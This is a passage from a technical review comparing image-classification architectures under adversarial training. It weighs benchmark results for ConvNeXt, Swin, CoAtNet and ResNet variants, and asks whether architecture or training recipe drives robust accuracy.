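Swin-L leads ResNet-101 by 20 points, but it has more than four times the parameters and a longer training recipe. It leads ConvNeXt-L, which is the same size and had a similar recipe, by only 2.2 points. These scores come from 1,000 test images, so each has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. The table provides little evidence that transformers in general have a large advantage, since ConvNeXt-L also beats ViT-B/16 by ten points, though with more than twice the parameters.

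Aishan Liu and several others from the RobustART team studied adversarial training more directly in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023). According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, they trained every network from random weights with the same hyperparameters. TRADES was the most effective loss, and CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, was notably robust. This design tests the effect of swapping networks in a fixed recipe, so a network that needed different settings could have ranked too low.

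### Forty pretrained networks with separate tuning

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* instead tunes each configuration separately. It covers 40 pretrained backbones (networks without their final classifier), which combine 19 architectures with different kinds of pretraining, such as supervised training on ImageNet, learning from captioned images, and adversarial training. The researchers fine-tuned every backbone with both plain adversarial training and TRADES, in three ways: updating all the weights for 50 epochs, doing so for only 5 epochs, or training only a new classifier for 50 epochs.

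The study used six small datasets (objects, aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite images), for a total of 40 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 configurations. The training attack took 10 steps with a per-pixel budget of 4/255. The tests used clean images, common corruptions, and AutoAttack with three ways of limiting the perturbation.

The study scores each network by how many others it beats on each of the 30 combinations of six datasets and five tests. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-B ranked first, using TRADES and supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. Two versions of CoAtNet-2 came next, and the best pure transformer, EVA02-B, came sixth. A convolutional network was also the best choice on each of the six datasets.

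The study also adds up each network's accuracy over the 30 pairings. Dividing these totals by 30 gives the average accuracies below, which include clean images and corruptions and so aren't comparable with robust accuracies elsewhere:

| Network | Supervised pretraining | TRADES (%) | Plain adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 56.7 | 50.4 |
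| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| CoAtNet-2 | ImageNet-12k, then ImageNet | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet | 60.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 41.7 | 37.7 |

The winning ConvNeXt-B drops 12.7 points when trained with plain adversarial training instead of TRADES, and about 11 when pretrained only on ImageNet. Both drops are larger than its lead over Swin-B. The benchmark includes Swin-B with only one kind of pretraining, the one in the second row of the table. With that pretraining, Swin-B has the higher average accuracy under both training losses, although ConvNeXt-B is slightly ahead in ranking points. ConvNeXt-B's first place therefore doesn't show that it would beat Swin-B after the same pretraining.

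The results also do not show a general advantage for convolution. Among medium-sized networks with ImageNet pretraining and TRADES, ConvNeXt-T averaged 52.0%, Swin-T 33.3% and ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, 29.6%. EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network, ranked last among all 80 combinations of backbone and loss. Something about ConvNeXt or its pretraining recipe seems to matter more than convolution.

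The amount of fine-tuning also changed the ranking. After only 5 epochs, the winning combination fell to 57th place in ranking points but was still sixth in average accuracy. Adversarially pretrained networks took the top four places.

The study's results all come from fine-tuning on datasets with at most about 7,000 training images, so they may not carry over to training from scratch on ImageNet. It tested only networks with up to about 90 million parameters. It tuned the learning rates, weight decay and learning-rate schedule but used AdamW and the same augmentation for every network, which may have held back older designs such as ResNet-50.

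Each configuration had 140 minutes for tuning, so slower networks got fewer trials. This probably worked against the largest networks, which makes their success more convincing, but it could distort comparisons between networks of similar size but different speed. The researchers also fixed the TRADES weight β at 1, while other studies often use 6.

### How much to credit the architecture

Huang, Lu and colleagues argue that architecture can affect robustness at least as much as the choice of adversarial training method. Their results support this if "method" means the loss. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, WRN-28-10 scored 51.0% with plain PGD training, 53.2% with TRADES and 52.9% with MART, a spread of 2.2 points. Replacing WRN-28-10 with RobustResNet-A1 added 1.5 to 5.1 points, depending on the loss.

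The ImageNet experiments of Peng and colleagues are also strong evidence that architecture improves robustness. They used the same training recipe for every model and kept the size at about 26 million parameters, and their changes raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by more than nine points. However, the recipe was a fast one with a single attack step, and almost a third of the gain came from the activation function.

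The opposing view, that most reported gains come from the recipe, looks stronger when the recipe includes training length and data as well as the loss. Switching from the baseline recipe to the best one with extra images raised WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 62.8%, a gain of 11 points with no change in architecture. RobustResNet-A1's largest lead over WRN-28-10 under the same attack was 2.8 points. Other leads disappeared when researchers matched the training. A transformer's nine-point lead over ResNet-50 vanished when both used GELU, and RobNet fell behind WRN-28-10 when both were trained with the same recipe.

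This objection is strongest against papers that train their own network but copy the baseline's score from elsewhere. It is much weaker against experiments that train both networks the same way several times, where gains of two or three points have been well above the variation between runs. Those gains could still depend on the training recipe, as RobustResNet-A1's leads under different losses suggest.

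With a strong training recipe, a better architecture may be most useful for saving computation. Trained with the longer recipe and no extra images, RobustResNet-A2 scored 60.00% under AutoAttack and WRN-70-16 scored 60.07%. RobustResNet-A2 has 39 million parameters, compared with 267 million for WRN-70-16, and needs about a quarter of the operations. The WRN-70-16 score again comes from another group's paper, so the tuning may differ, but an effect of a point or so would matter much less here than it would for a claimed lead of 0.9 points.
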